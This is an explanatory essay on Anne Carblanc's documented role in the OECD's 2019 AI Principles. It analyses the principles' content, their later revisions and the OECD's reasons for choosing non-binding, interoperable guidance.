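# Anne Carblanc and the OECD's case for "trustworthy AI" principles

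## Who is Anne Carblanc, and what has she said publicly about AI?

Anne Carblanc, a French magistrate by training, headed the Digital Economy Policy Division of the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD) while the OECD was preparing its principles on artificial intelligence. The OECD is a Paris-based body of 38 member countries that produces policy analysis and standards. Its AI Principles of May 2019 were the first AI standard agreed between governments. They consist of five values-based principles and five recommendations to governments. The OECD calls AI that meets the values-based principles "trustworthy AI".

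Carblanc's name comes up in connection with the principles because her division did the staff work on AI. Only two public statements about AI are attributed to her, one from November 2016 and one from June 2017, and both are known only from other people's summaries. No interview, article or signed foreword by her on AI has been found.

### Career and post

The fullest account of Carblanc's career is a short biography on the speakers' page of CSISAC's *Towards an Inclusive, Equitable, and Accountable Digital Economy* (2016), a forum held in Cancún alongside an OECD ministerial meeting. (CSISAC is the council through which non-governmental groups take part in the OECD's digital policy work.) She studied modern languages and literature, earned a master's in civil law from the University of Paris 1, and qualified as a *magistrat* (a judge or prosecutor) in the class of 1981. She spent ten years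 in the French judicial system. She was also secretary general of the CNIL, France's data protection authority, before joining the OECD in 1997 to work on privacy and information security. From 2009 to early 2012 she was special counsellor to the directors of the OECD's science and technology directorate, responsible for strategic planning and relations with non-member countries.

She took over the division between early 2012 and June 2016, when the biography already gives her that title. Audrey Plonk, who came from the chipmaker Intel, headed the division from 2019 to 2023, according to the European Internet Forum's *Speaker profile*. The transcript in the Internet Governance Forum's *Artificial Intelligence* (2019) records Plonk introducing herself as head of the division at a session in Berlin in the last week of November 2019. The handover therefore took place in the first eleven months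 of that year, and it is unclear whether Carblanc was still in post when ministers adopted the principles in May. No statement by Carblanc on AI from after the handover has surfaced.

The job is large, and AI was a small part of it for most of Carblanc's tenure. An OECD biography of Plonk, written just after her appointment, says the head carries out the programme of work of two committees of government delegates, one on digital economy policy and one on consumer policy. The committees had six working parties in Plonk's time. The subjects ranged from broadband to data flows to online security, and there is no reason to think the load was much lighter under Carblanc.

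### What the OECD can adopt, and what its staff can say

The OECD's founding convention of 1960 gives its Council, on which every member government sits, two main legal instruments. A Decision is legally binding on members. The best-known, from 1981, obliges each member to accept chemical safety tests that another member has carried out to OECD standards. A Recommendation is not legally binding, but governments that sign up to one, whether or not they belong to the OECD, make a political commitment to put it into practice, and the OECD then follows what they do. Both instruments normally need the agreement of all members. The AI Principles are part of a Recommendation, as are the OECD's privacy guidelines of 1980, which people at the early AI meetings repeatedly cited as the model to copy. Such texts can have influence without legal force. Digital Watch's *Organisation for Economic Co-operation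 and Development* notes that many national and global processes refer to OECD standards.

Carblanc belonged to the Secretariat, the permanent staff who do research, convene meetings and draft texts while governments make the decisions. A division head can sum up a meeting, list the problems a technology raises, describe work in progress and suggest what might come next. She cannot announce a position that the members have not agreed, and listeners will assume that her public remarks represent the organisation. These constraints limit what Carblanc was likely to say publicly. An official in her post could have greatly influenced a text while leaving almost no public trace, so the shortage of quotable remarks is weak evidence about how much she did in private.

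### From the 2016 forum to the 2019 Recommendation

The first push came from Japan, whose communications minister, Sanae Takaichi, proposed to her G7 counterparts in April 2016 that they work towards principles for AI development. They agreed. Japan brought eight draft principles, modelled on the OECD privacy guidelines: transparency, user assistance, controllability, security, safety, privacy, ethics and accountability. Susumu Hirano, a professor at Chuo University, presented them in Paris on 17 November 2016 at a half-day meeting described in the OECD's *Summary of the CDEP Technology Foresight Forum* (2017). CDEP is the Committee on Digital Economy Policy, one of the two committees that Carblanc's division served. The committee's delegates picked a new technology to examine every two years. They chose AI for the 2016 meeting, after earlier rounds that covered cloud computing, big data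 and the Internet of things, according to the OECD's *Technology Foresight Forum 2016* (2016).

Several speakers that day urged the OECD to write general guidelines on AI. Carblanc closed the meeting and outlined the next steps. The OECD would do analytical work in 2017 and bring governments, companies and civil society together in September of that year. Then, if the committee's members agreed, it could consider developing guidance or a draft Council Recommendation during 2018. This is her clearest documented part in the history of the principles. Eighteen months before the committee set up an expert group, she named in front of its delegates the kind of instrument they eventually chose. The summary doesn't show whether the idea was hers, Japan's or the committee chair's.

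The meeting planned for September 2017 took place on 26 and 27 October, as a conference in Paris called "AI: Intelligent Machines, Smart Policies". OECD OPSI, the OECD's observatory of public sector innovation, described it as part of Going Digital, a wider OECD project on digital policy. The OECD's *AI*, the report of the conference, records broad agreement that the speed of AI development called for national and international policy frameworks. CSISAC (2017) published its own account from the side of civil society. More than 40 speakers took part, and in the closing session Marc Rotenberg, president of the Electronic Privacy Information Center in Washington, pressed the OECD for a comprehensive framework on AI similar to its privacy guidelines. Douglas Frantz, the OECD's deputy secretary-general, summed up. CSISAC's account does not mention Carblanc, though she had announced the meeting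 eleven months earlier.

By the end of 2017, the public face of the work was Karine Perset, an economist in Carblanc's division. That December, at the Internet Governance Forum, an annual United Nations meeting, held that year in Geneva, Perset said that the OECD might work on a high-level, non-binding framework to help governments make policy (Saez, 2018, *Artificial Intelligence Holds Enticing Promise, Needs Framework, Say OECD, Microsoft, IEEE*). Her talk contains one of the earliest statements by a member of the OECD's staff that the future text would be non-binding. The live captions in the Internet Governance Forum's *AI* (2017) wrongly attribute the talk to Carolyn Nguyen, a Microsoft director on the same panel.

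In May 2018 the committee agreed to form an expert group on AI, known as AIGO, according to the Internet Governance Forum's description of the 2019 Berlin session. Its members came from governments, business, trade unions, universities and civil society. The group worked from September 2018 to February 2019, according to OECD slides in *AISIS outcomes*, and its task was to scope principles that would foster trust in AI. Carblanc's division supported the committee that created AIGO, so she presumably had some oversight of it, but her contribution to its meetings is unclear.

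Even then, a Recommendation was not certain. Perset and Nishigata (2018), in *OECD Work on Artificial Intelligence*, a set of slides for members of parliament dated 10 October 2018, listed the scoping of principles "in view of OECD Council Recommendation on AI?", with the question mark in the original. Carblanc had been just as careful two years before. The staff continued to treat the choice of instrument as one for governments, which had not yet decided.

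The OECD Council, meeting at ministerial level, adopted the *Recommendation on Artificial Intelligence* (2019) on 22 May 2019, on the committee's proposal. The OECD's 36 members at the time signed up, along with Argentina, Brazil, Colombia, Costa Rica, Peru and Romania, for the total reported in AIhub's *Forty-two countries adopt new OECD Principles on Artificial Intelligence* (2019). In June, G20 leaders welcomed AI principles drawn from the OECD's. Carblanc had spoken of developing a draft during 2018, so the finished text came perhaps half a year later than she had implied.

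### Her statements on AI

The longer of her two statements is the rest of that November 2016 closing speech. She was addressing the committee's delegates and the invited speakers, who included researchers, Japanese officials and staff of IBM, Google, Facebook and Microsoft. She said that people were only beginning to understand the impact of AI, and that it raised challenges in employment and redistribution, in security, privacy, responsibility and transparency, and in training and continuing education. She also noted a consensus on the need for "human-centric AI", which at the forum meant roughly AI designed to respect people and the rules their societies have made.

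The OECD summary uses indirect speech throughout, so it probably gets the gist of Carblanc's remarks right, but the wording may not be hers. It names Carblanc and Perset as its two contacts, which suggests that her own division produced it and that she would have had the chance to correct a misreport. It would still be a mistake to read the passage as her personal programme, because she was summing up a discussion and her list follows it closely. Security, privacy and transparency are all among the eight draft principles Hirano had presented for Japan earlier that day, and responsibility is close to another of them, accountability.

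Her claim of consensus also needs qualifying, because the participants agreed on the phrase more than on what would follow from it. One observed that Europeans tended to discuss AI ethics in terms of privacy and fundamental rights, while North Americans concentrated on discrimination. Others asked how "ethics by design" could work across borders when both ethics and the laws that codify it are often national. Some thought governments might have to prohibit certain applications, including autonomous weapons. Cornelia Kutterer of Microsoft wanted older laws modernised and privacy practices loosened enough to let companies reuse data. They could all accept the word "human-centric", and the G7's ministers for industry and digital technology put it into their declaration the following September.

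The second statement comes from the OECD Forum, the organisation's annual public event. The programme (OECD, 2017) lists Carblanc as the first of five opening speakers at "Me, Myself & A.I.", a three-hour session on 6 June 2017. The others were a McKinsey partner, the founder of a French AI start-up, the Italian government's commissioner for digital matters and the Danish minister for science. *Me, Myself and A.I*, a set of unsigned and undated notes taken at the session, condenses her remarks to one line, which lists employment, legal liability and bias as the three challenges AI poses.

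Employment was also on her 2016 list, and liability is a narrower version of what she then called responsibility, but bias is new. Speakers at the 2016 forum had warned that AI picks up the prejudices in its data, but the OECD's record of her closing summary doesn't include the point. A single line in a stranger's notes is too little to show that her thinking, or the division's, had changed in seven months, and she may well have said far more than the note-taker wrote down. In the same notes, the Danish minister, Søren Pind, worries that AI might concentrate power and capital, and the Italian commissioner, Diego Piacentini, argues that states should promote technology as well as regulate and tax it. In the line attributed to her, Carblanc names problems and proposes nothing, which is about what one would expect from an OECD official when the organisation's members had not yet decided anything.

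Carblanc may have made a third appearance, at the 2018 Internet Governance Forum. The Forum's *Developing principles for AI in society* (2018), a proposal for a 90-minute workshop, lists her as a confirmed speaker who would outline the OECD's work on principles for AI policy and international co-operation. Urs Gasser of Harvard was to moderate, and a European Commission official was also to speak. This would have been her talk most closely related to the principles, given while AIGO was drafting them. No transcript or report of the session has turned up, and the proposal is weak evidence that the panel met or that she attended. It is also uncertain whether she spoke at the October 2017 conference or at the AI session of the OECD's Going Digital Summit on 12 March 2019, which Digital Watch's *Realising the potential of new digital technologies* (2019) covers.

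In her two surviving statements, Carblanc does not use the phrase "trustworthy AI" or give a reason for preferring a non-binding text or one that works across borders. The closest she came was suggesting in 2016 that OECD guidance should build on work already under way in Japan, the United States, the United Kingdom and the private sector. The case for the principles has to be credited to the OECD as an institution, and parts of it to colleagues such as Perset, who argued them aloud.

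## What do the OECD's five principles and five recommendations ask for?

The five principles and five recommendations take up about three pages of the OECD's *Recommendation of the Council on Artificial Intelligence* (2019). The OECD changed the text in November 2023 and May 2024, when Carblanc no longer headed the division, so only the 2019 wording dates from her time.

None of her surviving remarks explains any of the ten principles and recommendations. Hirano's slides for a Japanese government panel, *OECD (経済協力開発機構) 技術予測フォーラム 報告* (2016), reduced her closing speech of that November to the timetable for a possible Recommendation. The challenges she listed in the speech all appear in the final text. Privacy, transparency, security and responsibility are in the principles, and employment, training and the sharing of benefits are in the recommendation on the labour market. But these were common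 topics at the meeting, so the match is poor evidence of her own influence.

The 2019 text defines an AI system as a machine-based system that pursues objectives set by humans and makes "predictions, recommendations, or decisions influencing real or virtual environments", with varying degrees of autonomy. AI actors are "those who play an active role in the AI system lifecycle", which runs from design and data collection to operation and monitoring. This covers companies that buy and use a system as well as those that build it. "Stakeholders" also include everyone the system affects, directly or indirectly. The principle on inclusive growth addresses all stakeholders, while the other four assign duties to AI actors.

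### The five values-based principles, as adopted in 2019

Under the principle of inclusive growth, sustainable development and well-being, stakeholders should steer AI towards good outcomes "for people and the planet", such as greater human creativity, the inclusion of underrepresented groups, less inequality and the protection of natural environments. It would be hard to show that anyone had broken this principle, because it names desirable results but no particular act. It also gives no guidance on a system that raises productivity but widens pay gaps. In its five-year review of the text, the OECD (2024) interpreted the principle as also endorsing energy-efficient AI design, though few readers would infer this from the wording.

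The principle of human-centred values and fairness requires AI actors to respect the rule of law, human rights and democratic values throughout a system's life. The many values listed include dignity, privacy, non-discrimination and labour rights. Actors should also build in safeguards, but the only example given is "capacity for human determination", which is unclear. The equally official French version, the OECD's *Recommandation du Conseil sur l’intelligence artificielle* (2019), is more definite and calls for humans to have the capacity to make the final decision. The plain-language summary that AIhub carried in May 2019 uses a looser phrase, "enabling human intervention where necessary". If a bank lets software refuse loans but allows refused customers to appeal to a member of staff, the arrangement fits the summary and arguably the English, but is hard to reconcile with the French.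 The principle also does not define "fairness".

Under the transparency and explainability principle, AI actors should provide "meaningful information" for four purposes. It should help people understand AI systems in general, know when they are dealing with one (including at work), and understand outcomes that affect them. It should also enable people harmed by an outcome to challenge it, by explaining in plain terms the factors and logic behind it. AI actors do not have to publish code or training data. The principle does not specify who must hear a challenge or what remedy should follow if it succeeds.

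Under the principle of robustness, security and safety, a system should work properly in normal use, foreseeable misuse and other adverse conditions, without posing an "unreasonable safety risk". To support this, AI actors should ensure traceability by keeping records of datasets, processes and decisions, so that someone can later work out why the system produced a given result. They should also continuously manage risk, covering privacy, digital security, safety and bias. The principle sets no threshold for unreasonable risk and no test that a system has to pass before release.

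In 2019, the accountability principle was a single sentence stating that AI actors should be accountable for the proper functioning of their systems and for respecting the other four principles. It did not specify to whom they should be accountable. The French heading is "Responsabilité", a word that also covers legal liability, which was one of the three challenges in Carblanc's 2017 remarks. Neither version specifies who pays when several firms contribute to a failure.

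Four of the five principles come with a qualifier about the context and the "state of art". This qualifier lets one text cover both a spam filter and a surgical robot, but it also gives any AI actor an argument for doing less. The European Union's ethics guidelines of April 2019 also aimed for trustworthy AI. In *Les lignes directrices en matière d'éthique dans le domaine de l'intelligence artificielle*, Gasparotti compared the OECD principles with the EU guidelines and found no significant difference in substance, but judged the EU's clearer and more detailed.

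### The principles applied to a hiring system

In an invented example, a software company trains a model on ten years of its clients' hiring records. A supermarket chain buys the model and uses it to rank 4,000 applicants for 200 jobs, and its recruiters interview only the top 400. Both companies are AI actors, and the applicants are stakeholders. The Recommendation divides responsibilities between AI actors only "according to their respective roles", so the split below is one reasonable reading.

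| Principle | The developer would | The employer would |
|---|---|---|
| Inclusive growth and well-being | check whether the model shuts out people who already struggle to find work | ask whether the ranking does anything for applicants, besides saving recruiters time |
| Human-centred values and fairness | compare scores by sex, age, ethnicity and disability, and use only data relevant to the job | let recruiters overrule the ranking, and give them time to do so |
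| Transparency and explainability | supply the main reasons for each score in plain language | tell applicants that software ranks them, explain rejections and take complaints |
| Robustness, security and safety | test the model on unusual CVs and on CVs written to trick it, and document the training data | keep a record of scores and decisions, and monitor results after launch |
| Accountability | answer for faults in the model | answer for choosing the model and for the rejections |

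Problems are most likely to show up when scores are compared. If past managers preferred people without career breaks, the model will learn to mark breaks down, and women who have taken maternity leave will lose out even though the model has no data on sex. The OECD's *Public policy considerations* (2019), a chapter of its book on AI in society, warns that existing biases, including those of gender and race, can carry over into the digital world in this way. Detecting the bias requires knowing which applicants are women, and data on ethnicity or disability are even more sensitive. The same principle covers both non-discrimination, which is a reason to collect such data, and privacy, which is a reason not to.

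Explainability can also conflict with accuracy. The word "accuracy" appears in none of the ten provisions, but the robustness principle requires systems to function "appropriately", which a system that ranks people badly hardly does. Suppose the developer offers two products. One is a points system that uses six factors, and 70% of the people it recommends are still in the job after a year. The other is a neural network that uses several hundred factors, and 78% of the people it recommends are still there. The employer can tell someone whom the points system rejected that she lost marks for being unable to work weekends. With the network, the developer can offer only an approximate list of influential factors, which may not reflect how the model reached her score. In *AI society*, an article for the OECD's own magazine, Clarke (2019) acknowledged that it may be impossible to explain the decisions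 of some AI systems, and asked what scope people would then have to challenge them.

The 2019 wording favours the points system, since a rejected applicant should be able to contest the result using its factors and logic. An employer could reply that explanations need only be "consistent with the state of art", and that better matches are good for workers too. The Recommendation describes the principles as complementary and does not rank them, so it gives no basis for choosing between the two. An employer who took the risk-management duty seriously would at least check that the extra eight points were real before giving up the explanation.

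Binding law can be more specific. According to the OECD's review, the EU's AI Act classes certain recruitment systems as high-risk and sets legal requirements for them, including on data quality, documentation, human oversight and accuracy.

### The five recommendations to governments

The recommendations to governments are looser than the principles. They set no spending target and no deadline for governments to act. The only deadlines in the 2019 text are for the OECD's own digital policy committee, which had to report on practical guidance by the end of 2019 and on implementation within five years. The national policies below come from the OECD's review, which matched government policies to each recommendation, though a match doesn't mean that the Recommendation caused the policy.

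On research and development, governments "should consider" long-term public investment and encourage private investment, including in work on the social, legal and ethical side of AI. They should do the same with investment in open datasets that are representative and protect privacy. France's national AI research programme, which started before the Recommendation existed, put €445 million into the field between 2018 and 2022.

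The recommendation on a digital ecosystem covers the technology, infrastructure, and ways of sharing data, code, models and know-how that developers need. It specifically mentions data trusts, in which people or organisations jointly manage and share data for a set purpose. The United Kingdom has created some.

Under the recommendation on an enabling policy environment, governments should ease the move from research to deployment, for example by letting firms test systems in controlled conditions. Spain and the European Commission set up such a "regulatory sandbox" in 2022 to try out the future AI Act on real applications and suggest changes to it. Governments should also review their regulations "to encourage innovation and competition for trustworthy AI". Some speakers at the 2016 forum thought governments might have to prohibit certain uses of AI, but none of the ten provisions, in their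 original or current form, recommends a ban.

The recommendation on skills and the labour market covers training throughout working life, support for people who lose their jobs, and social dialogue (talks that involve employers and unions). It also covers safety and job quality where AI is in use, and fair sharing of the benefits. In Sweden, ten universities have partnered to develop AI courses for working professionals. The recommendation leaves each country to decide how much support displaced workers should receive and who should pay for it.

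Finally, international co-operation means sharing knowledge, developing global technical standards and agreeing on comparable measurements of AI. A recent example is a framework for companies to report on how they follow the G7's code of conduct for developers of advanced AI. The code came out of the Hiroshima Process, which the G7 began in 2023. The OECD launched the framework in February 2025, according to its *Artificial intelligence update and media planner* (2025), and was still promoting it in June 2026 at an event called *Advancing International Cooperation on Artificial Intelligence* (2026).

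### What changed in 2023 and 2024

The November 2023 revision changed only the definition of an AI system. Objectives no longer have to be "human-defined" and can be "explicit or implicit", which allows for goals that a system picks up from its training examples. The system "infers, from the input it receives, how to generate outputs", and outputs now include "content", which brings in generative AI such as chatbots. The older definition covered a chatbot's essay awkwardly at best, because an essay is not obviously a prediction, a recommendation or a decision. The revision also added that some systems keep adapting after deployment. The OECD counts both machine learning and knowledge-based approaches among the techniques the definition typically covers. The hiring model falls under either definition.

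The May 2024 revision was broader. The current edition of the OECD's *Recommendation of the Council on Artificial Intelligence* (2019) opens with a list of the changes, and the April 2024 review gives the reasons for most of them.

The OECD changed the heading "Human-centred values and fairness", used in Carblanc's time, to "Respect for the rule of law, human rights and democratic values ...". It wanted the heading to reflect what the principle already contained, and to give privacy more prominence because of generative AI. Under the revised text, AI actors should also address misinformation and disinformation that AI amplifies, while respecting freedom of expression. The OECD also replaced "human determination" with "human agency and oversight" and added an explicit mention of misuse. Oversight is clearer, but it is a weaker requirement than the final human decision in the French text of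 2019, since a supervisor can oversee a system without deciding each case.

The revised transparency principle adds that AI actors should explain a system's capabilities and limitations and give information about the sources of its data. But it weakens another request, because they should now give plain information about factors and logic only "where feasible and useful", a condition missing from the 2019 text. The supermarket chain would therefore find the neural network easier to defend.

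The clause on unsafe systems is entirely new. Under it, mechanisms should exist so that people can override, repair or safely decommission a system that risks "undue harm" or shows "undesired behaviour". The OECD's review linked the clause to the debate at the United Kingdom's AI safety summit in November 2023 about humans losing control of AI. The idea was much older, since controllability was one of Japan's eight draft principles, and Hirano had the impression in 2016 that it was among the three that struck the Paris audience most. Yet the 2019 text only acknowledged that operators might decide to retire a system and did not require that they be able to. The new clause does not specify who must put the mechanisms in place. In the hiring case, the duty would sensibly fall on both companies, and the employer would need enough recruiters to read applications if it switched the model off.

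The OECD moved traceability and risk management from the robustness principle to the accountability principle because it had concluded that they applied to all the principles. AI actors should now also co-operate with suppliers and users to manage risks. The risks listed include threats to intellectual property and "harmful bias", which was "bias" in the 2019 text.

The most important change for the OECD's international case is in the meaning of "interoperable". In 2019 the word referred to data and technology, not to law. The recommendation on research presented open datasets as a way to "improve interoperability and use of standards", and the one on international co-operation called for technical standards for "interoperable and trustworthy AI". By December 2022 the OECD's staff were openly arguing that different countries' laws should work together. Perset (2022) wrote in *OECD & Trustworthy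 AI*, slides for a talk at the Lisbon Council, that "regulations and standards need to be interoperable".

The 2024 revision kept both of the older passages and added three. Governments should foster an "interoperable digital ecosystem", and "interoperable governance" now appears in both the heading and the body of the recommendation on the policy environment. The OECD uses the latter term to mean compatible frameworks that can deal with common problems, and expressly distinguishes it from technical interoperability. In *Shaping a human-centric approach to artificial intelligence*, it now presents the principles as a whole as a basis for international co-operation and interoperability. The text from Carblanc's time called for governments to co-operate and for a "stable policy environment", but interoperable regulation became an explicit aim only five years later.

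## Why did the OECD choose non-binding principles meant to work across borders?

The OECD chose non-binding principles partly out of institutional habit. Its recommendations are generally non-binding, as Lucia Russo, an AI policy analyst at the organisation, notes in a hearing transcript from Ville de Paris (2025). The OECD could legally have adopted a binding Decision on AI, but no proposal for one has surfaced.

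In the Geneva talk of December 2017, the OECD's speaker described the possible non-binding framework as a checklist for governments. Saez, who was in the room, names Perset as the speaker and gives her job title, but Digital Watch names Carblanc. If Digital Watch is right, the talk would be Carblanc's third known statement on AI and might make her the first OECD official to call publicly for a non-binding text. Saez is probably right, since a note-taker could easily have copied Carblanc's name from a programme. Digital Watch's summary also omits the non-binding framework.

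The OECD had reasons specific to AI as well. They are scattered across speeches, slides and official texts, mostly from 2017 to 2019, and together they make roughly this argument:

1. AI is changing quickly, and nobody can foresee its uses well.
2. AI systems cross borders, so purely national policies will clash or leave gaps.
3. Governments with different legal systems can agree on principles sooner than on detailed rules.
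4. Much existing law already applies to AI, and governments need time to find out where it falls short.
5. People will not adopt AI that they distrust, and companies will not invest if policy is unpredictable.
6. Governments should therefore start with a general, non-binding text that gives them shared terms and aims, and each should then write its own rules.

### How strong the reasons are

In October 2018, Perset and Nishigata listed "AI is moving fast, so should governments" among the findings of the OECD's earlier events. The OECD also wanted the 2019 text to be flexible enough "to stand the test of time". The text's definition of an AI system needed replacing after four and a half years, but it was easy to correct. According to the OECD, the digital policy committee approved a new definition on 16 October 2023 and the Council adopted it 23 days later. By comparison, the EU's AI Act took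 more than three years to get from proposal to law.

Japan's vice-minister Masahiko Tominaga argued in Geneva that international discussion was essential because AI services would reach across networks. This is a good reason for an international text, but it doesn't favour a non-binding one, since governments regulate aircraft, which also cross borders, under binding treaties.

The case for soft law depends heavily on governments being able to agree on non-binding principles sooner than on a binding treaty. Nobody at the OECD seems to have spelled this out at the time, but the timetable supports it. The OECD adopted the Recommendation only eight months after the expert group first met. The Council of Europe, a human rights organisation with 46 member countries, began preparing a binding convention on AI in 2019 and opened it for signature in September 2024. In the Internet Governance Forum's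 *Towards a global, risk-adaptive AI governance framework* (2024), Thomas Schneider, who had chaired the negotiations, describes the convention as a very general requirement for states to have working mechanisms that identify risks and provide remedies. The convention creates legal obligations, but it still leaves most of the detail to governments.

In Geneva, Perset said that part of the OECD's work was to find out where current legal frameworks could apply to AI and where new safeguards might be needed. According to the Internet Governance Forum's captions, Tominaga stressed that Japan's draft guidelines were non-binding and that the experts behind them did not intend to regulate AI. Perset saw a non-binding text as a possible step towards regulation, while Tominaga seems to have preferred it to regulation.

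In the 2019 preamble, governments said they hoped to make trustworthiness "a competitive parameter in the global marketplace". This only works if buyers can tell which systems are trustworthy, and the Recommendation provides no test or label to help them.

### The privacy guidelines as a precedent

The OECD's 1980 *Guidelines on the Protection of Privacy and Transborder Flows of Personal Data* addressed a similar problem. Computers could send large amounts of personal data abroad within seconds, and countries were writing different laws about it. Under the guidelines, organisations should collect data lawfully, state what the data are for, keep to that purpose, protect the data, and let people see and correct their records. The OECD also recommended that governments not restrict data flows more than privacy requires.

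The guidelines spread widely. Mondaq's *International economic organisation OECD publishes revised guidelines on the protection of privacy* describes them as the basis of many countries' data protection laws, including those in Europe. Australia's Privacy Act of 1988 cites them in its preamble. But nine OECD members had already passed privacy laws by 1980 and five more had drafted them, so the guidelines partly recorded what governments were already doing. Binding European law later restricted data exports to countries with weaker protection, which also pushed other governments to converge. It is hard to say how much of the spread the OECD caused.

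By 2013 nearly 99 countries had some form of privacy law, but Mondaq reported that differences between those laws could still hinder data flows. When the OECD revised the guidelines that year, after 33 years, one of its main aims was "improved interoperability", according to InfoBytes Blog's *OECD Revises Privacy Guidelines*. The EU's highest court has since struck down two arrangements for sending personal data to the United States, in 2015 and 2020, although the United States and most EU countries had endorsed the same OECD guidelines. The precedent is good evidence that a non-binding text can supply the vocabulary of later laws, but much weaker evidence that those laws will work together.

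AI is a more promising case in one respect, because the OECD acted earlier. Only a few countries had even a national AI strategy in 2017, according to the OECD's 2024 review, so there was less existing law to reconcile.

In other respects, AI is harder to regulate than privacy. A legislature can copy a rule that organisations may use data only for a stated purpose into a statute almost word for word, but it can't do the same with a rule that AI systems should be robust, because a test for a hiring model is useless for a surgical robot. Schneider compares AI to engines. He points out that countries have no single regulation for engines but have thousands of legal and technical norms for the vehicles that contain them, the drivers and the infrastructure. If he is right, general principles will achieve less for AI than they did for privacy.

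### One product in two countries

Suppose the developer of the hiring model described earlier sells it to employers in two countries, A and B. Both countries have written the OECD's 2019 definition of an AI system into law, and the model meets that definition because it makes recommendations about applicants. Both also use the OECD's four phases of a system's life: design, data and models; verification and validation; deployment; and operation and monitoring.

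The two countries' laws still differ. Country A requires an outside audit before sale, which is part of verification. Country B requires a yearly report on rejection rates for men and women, which is part of monitoring. The developer spends 60 days documenting its data and design in a single file that both regulators can read. The audit takes another 20 days and the report 15, for a total of 95 days.

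Without the shared terms, country A's law might cover only systems that learn from data, while country B's covers any software that helps make decisions about people. If the developer also sells a simple points system with hand-written rules, that system is exempt in A and regulated in B. The two countries require the background documentation in different forms, so the developer has to produce it twice, which raises the total for the hiring model to 155 days. Regulators in A treat retraining the model on new data as maintenance, while those in B treat the retrained model as a new product that needs fresh approval. To save money, the developer updates the model in A and leaves the old version running in B. If B's regulator then discovers that the model marks down women who have taken career breaks, A's regulator can't tell whether the finding applies to the newer version.

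Shared terms save the company money and let regulators learn from each other, but they do not oblige country B to accept country A's audit. In 1981, the OECD used a binding Decision to require countries to accept each other's chemical safety tests, which counts against the view that soft law is enough for interoperability.

Real definitions fall between the two versions of the example. The law firm White & Case notes that the EU's definition is based on the OECD's but not identical to it, and that the EU's wording leaves substantial doubt. In February 2025 the European Commission published guidelines to clarify the definition.

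### Technical standards and compatible laws

In the hiring case, a technical standard might specify the formula for comparing men's and women's rejection rates. The laws would be interoperable if regulators in both countries accepted the resulting figure as evidence. The 2019 text explicitly supported only technical interoperability, although its shared definitions were useful for both kinds. The OECD added the legal kind in 2024, citing the growing number of AI policies around the world.

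OECD officials now present technical standards as a route to compatible laws. The OECD's *Jerry Sheehan's speech at AI Standards Hub Global Summit* (2025) says a keynote by its director for science, technology and innovation was partly about the role of standards in "enabling regulatory interoperability". The route is slow. Schneider said in December 2024 that the EU had asked its standards bodies two years earlier for technical norms to implement the AI Act, and that the two sides were still struggling to understand each other. He also thought countries might harmonise technical norms but not their cultural expectations about risk.

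### What stands in for enforcement

The OECD expects governments that sign up to the Recommendation to "do their best" to implement it, and relies on reporting, published comparisons and peer pressure to hold them to that.

Twice a year the OECD invites a contact point in each participating government to report on AI policies, including details such as budgets and target groups. The answers go into a public database that lets users compare countries. It held more than 270 initiatives from over 47 countries in November 2019, and 1,020 from 70 jurisdictions by January 2024. The digital policy committee uses this material and a questionnaire to government delegates to report to the OECD Council. It delivered interim reports in 2021 and 2023 and a five-year report in April 2024. The idea is that governments with little to report will feel some embarrassment in front of their peers, and that officials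 who need ideas can borrow them from other countries.

The database probably works better for borrowing policies than for embarrassing governments, because governments describe their own policies and counting initiatives rewards announcements. A country could list ten programmes while its police used a system that nobody could explain. The OECD's review found that Adherents were implementing the Recommendation, but acknowledged that mechanisms for monitoring and evaluating national AI strategies were still rare, so the database often can't show whether the policies work.

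The reports to the Council may also become infrequent. The 2019 text called for them "regularly" after the first one. The current version requires the next report by May 2029, five years after the revision, and then at least one every ten years. Ten years is a long gap between reports on AI, whose rapid development was a main reason for choosing soft law.

### The Berlin session and later statements

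Plonk, Carblanc's successor, opened the OECD's session at the Internet Governance Forum in Berlin on 26 November 2019, citing the privacy guidelines and the new AI principles as examples of OECD standards. Perset said the AI principles were not binding but represented "a strong political commitment" to use them as a common reference for national policies. She acknowledged that some regions, including Africa, had not been closely involved.

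In the discussion, Robert Strayer, a US official, presented the principles as an expression of values that democracies share, and contrasted them with China's use of facial recognition to identify people whom it then sent to camps. Later in the same hour, a Chinese speaker said that her government had similar principles of its own. Iida said he was personally impressed to have reached agreement with China on the G20's version, which he described as identical to the OECD's. If the United States and China can both accept a sentence about human rights and privacy while disagreeing this deeply about surveillance, the sentence does not commit either of them to very much, which was one drawback of reaching agreement quickly.

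Other speakers were already discussing measures beyond the principles. A speaker from Singapore called them "an important, yet insufficient step" and described the detailed guidance that Singapore's government had written for companies that January. Katarzyna Gorgol, from the EU's delegation to the United Nations, said that existing laws on data and consumer protection already applied to AI, and that the incoming European Commission had announced an AI initiative for its first 100 days.

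As those plans became laws and codes, the OECD's argument changed. Before 2019, its staff argued for a text that could guide governments before they legislated. In December 2024, Russo told the Internet Governance Forum how the OECD promoted interoperability between existing frameworks. She also put more emphasis on risk, arguing that duties should be proportionate to the danger each system poses. To help with this, the OECD had published a scheme in 2022 that classifies systems by their effects on people and the planet, economic context, data, model and task. In the 2019 principles, the OECD had asked AI actors to manage risk but had given them no such scheme.

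Russo described two newer tools that might partly make up for weak enforcement. One was the company reporting framework for the G7's code of conduct, then still in preparation, which extends the OECD's method of public reporting from governments to the firms that build AI. The other was a monitor that collects AI incidents, so that governments can see where harm occurs before deciding which uses to treat as high-risk. Incident data could at least show where the policies that governments report in the policy database have failed to prevent harm.

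## How did outside commentators receive the approach, and what has come of it?

Early commentators mostly welcomed the OECD's text but disagreed about how much a non-binding agreement could achieve. They wrote about the text or about soft law in general, and none of those discussed here mentioned Carblanc.

### Reactions in 2019

Jessica Cussins Newman, a research fellow at the University of California, Berkeley, published an opinion piece in The Hill the week after the adoption, titled *3 reasons you should pay attention to the OECD AI principles*. She argued that the principles should not be dismissed as one more non-binding list and called them a new "global reference point" for governing AI. Her main evidence was the list of signatories. The United States had signed at a time when governments were wary of international agreements, and any country that shared democratic values could follow,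 she wrote. She thought the European Commission's ethics guidelines of the previous month were important but might struggle to spread beyond Europe. She also found the OECD's text surprisingly comprehensive for its length.

The Batch, a newsletter from the education company DeepLearning.AI, was less enthusiastic. *Toward A Smarter Globe*, an unsigned news item, objected that governments had agreed on no way to enforce the recommendations and had no plan for putting them into practice. The first objection was accurate, but the second was a little unfair, because the Recommendation instructed the OECD's digital policy committee to develop practical guidance and report on its progress by the end of 2019. The Batch still called the text "an important step" and left open whether governments would act on it.

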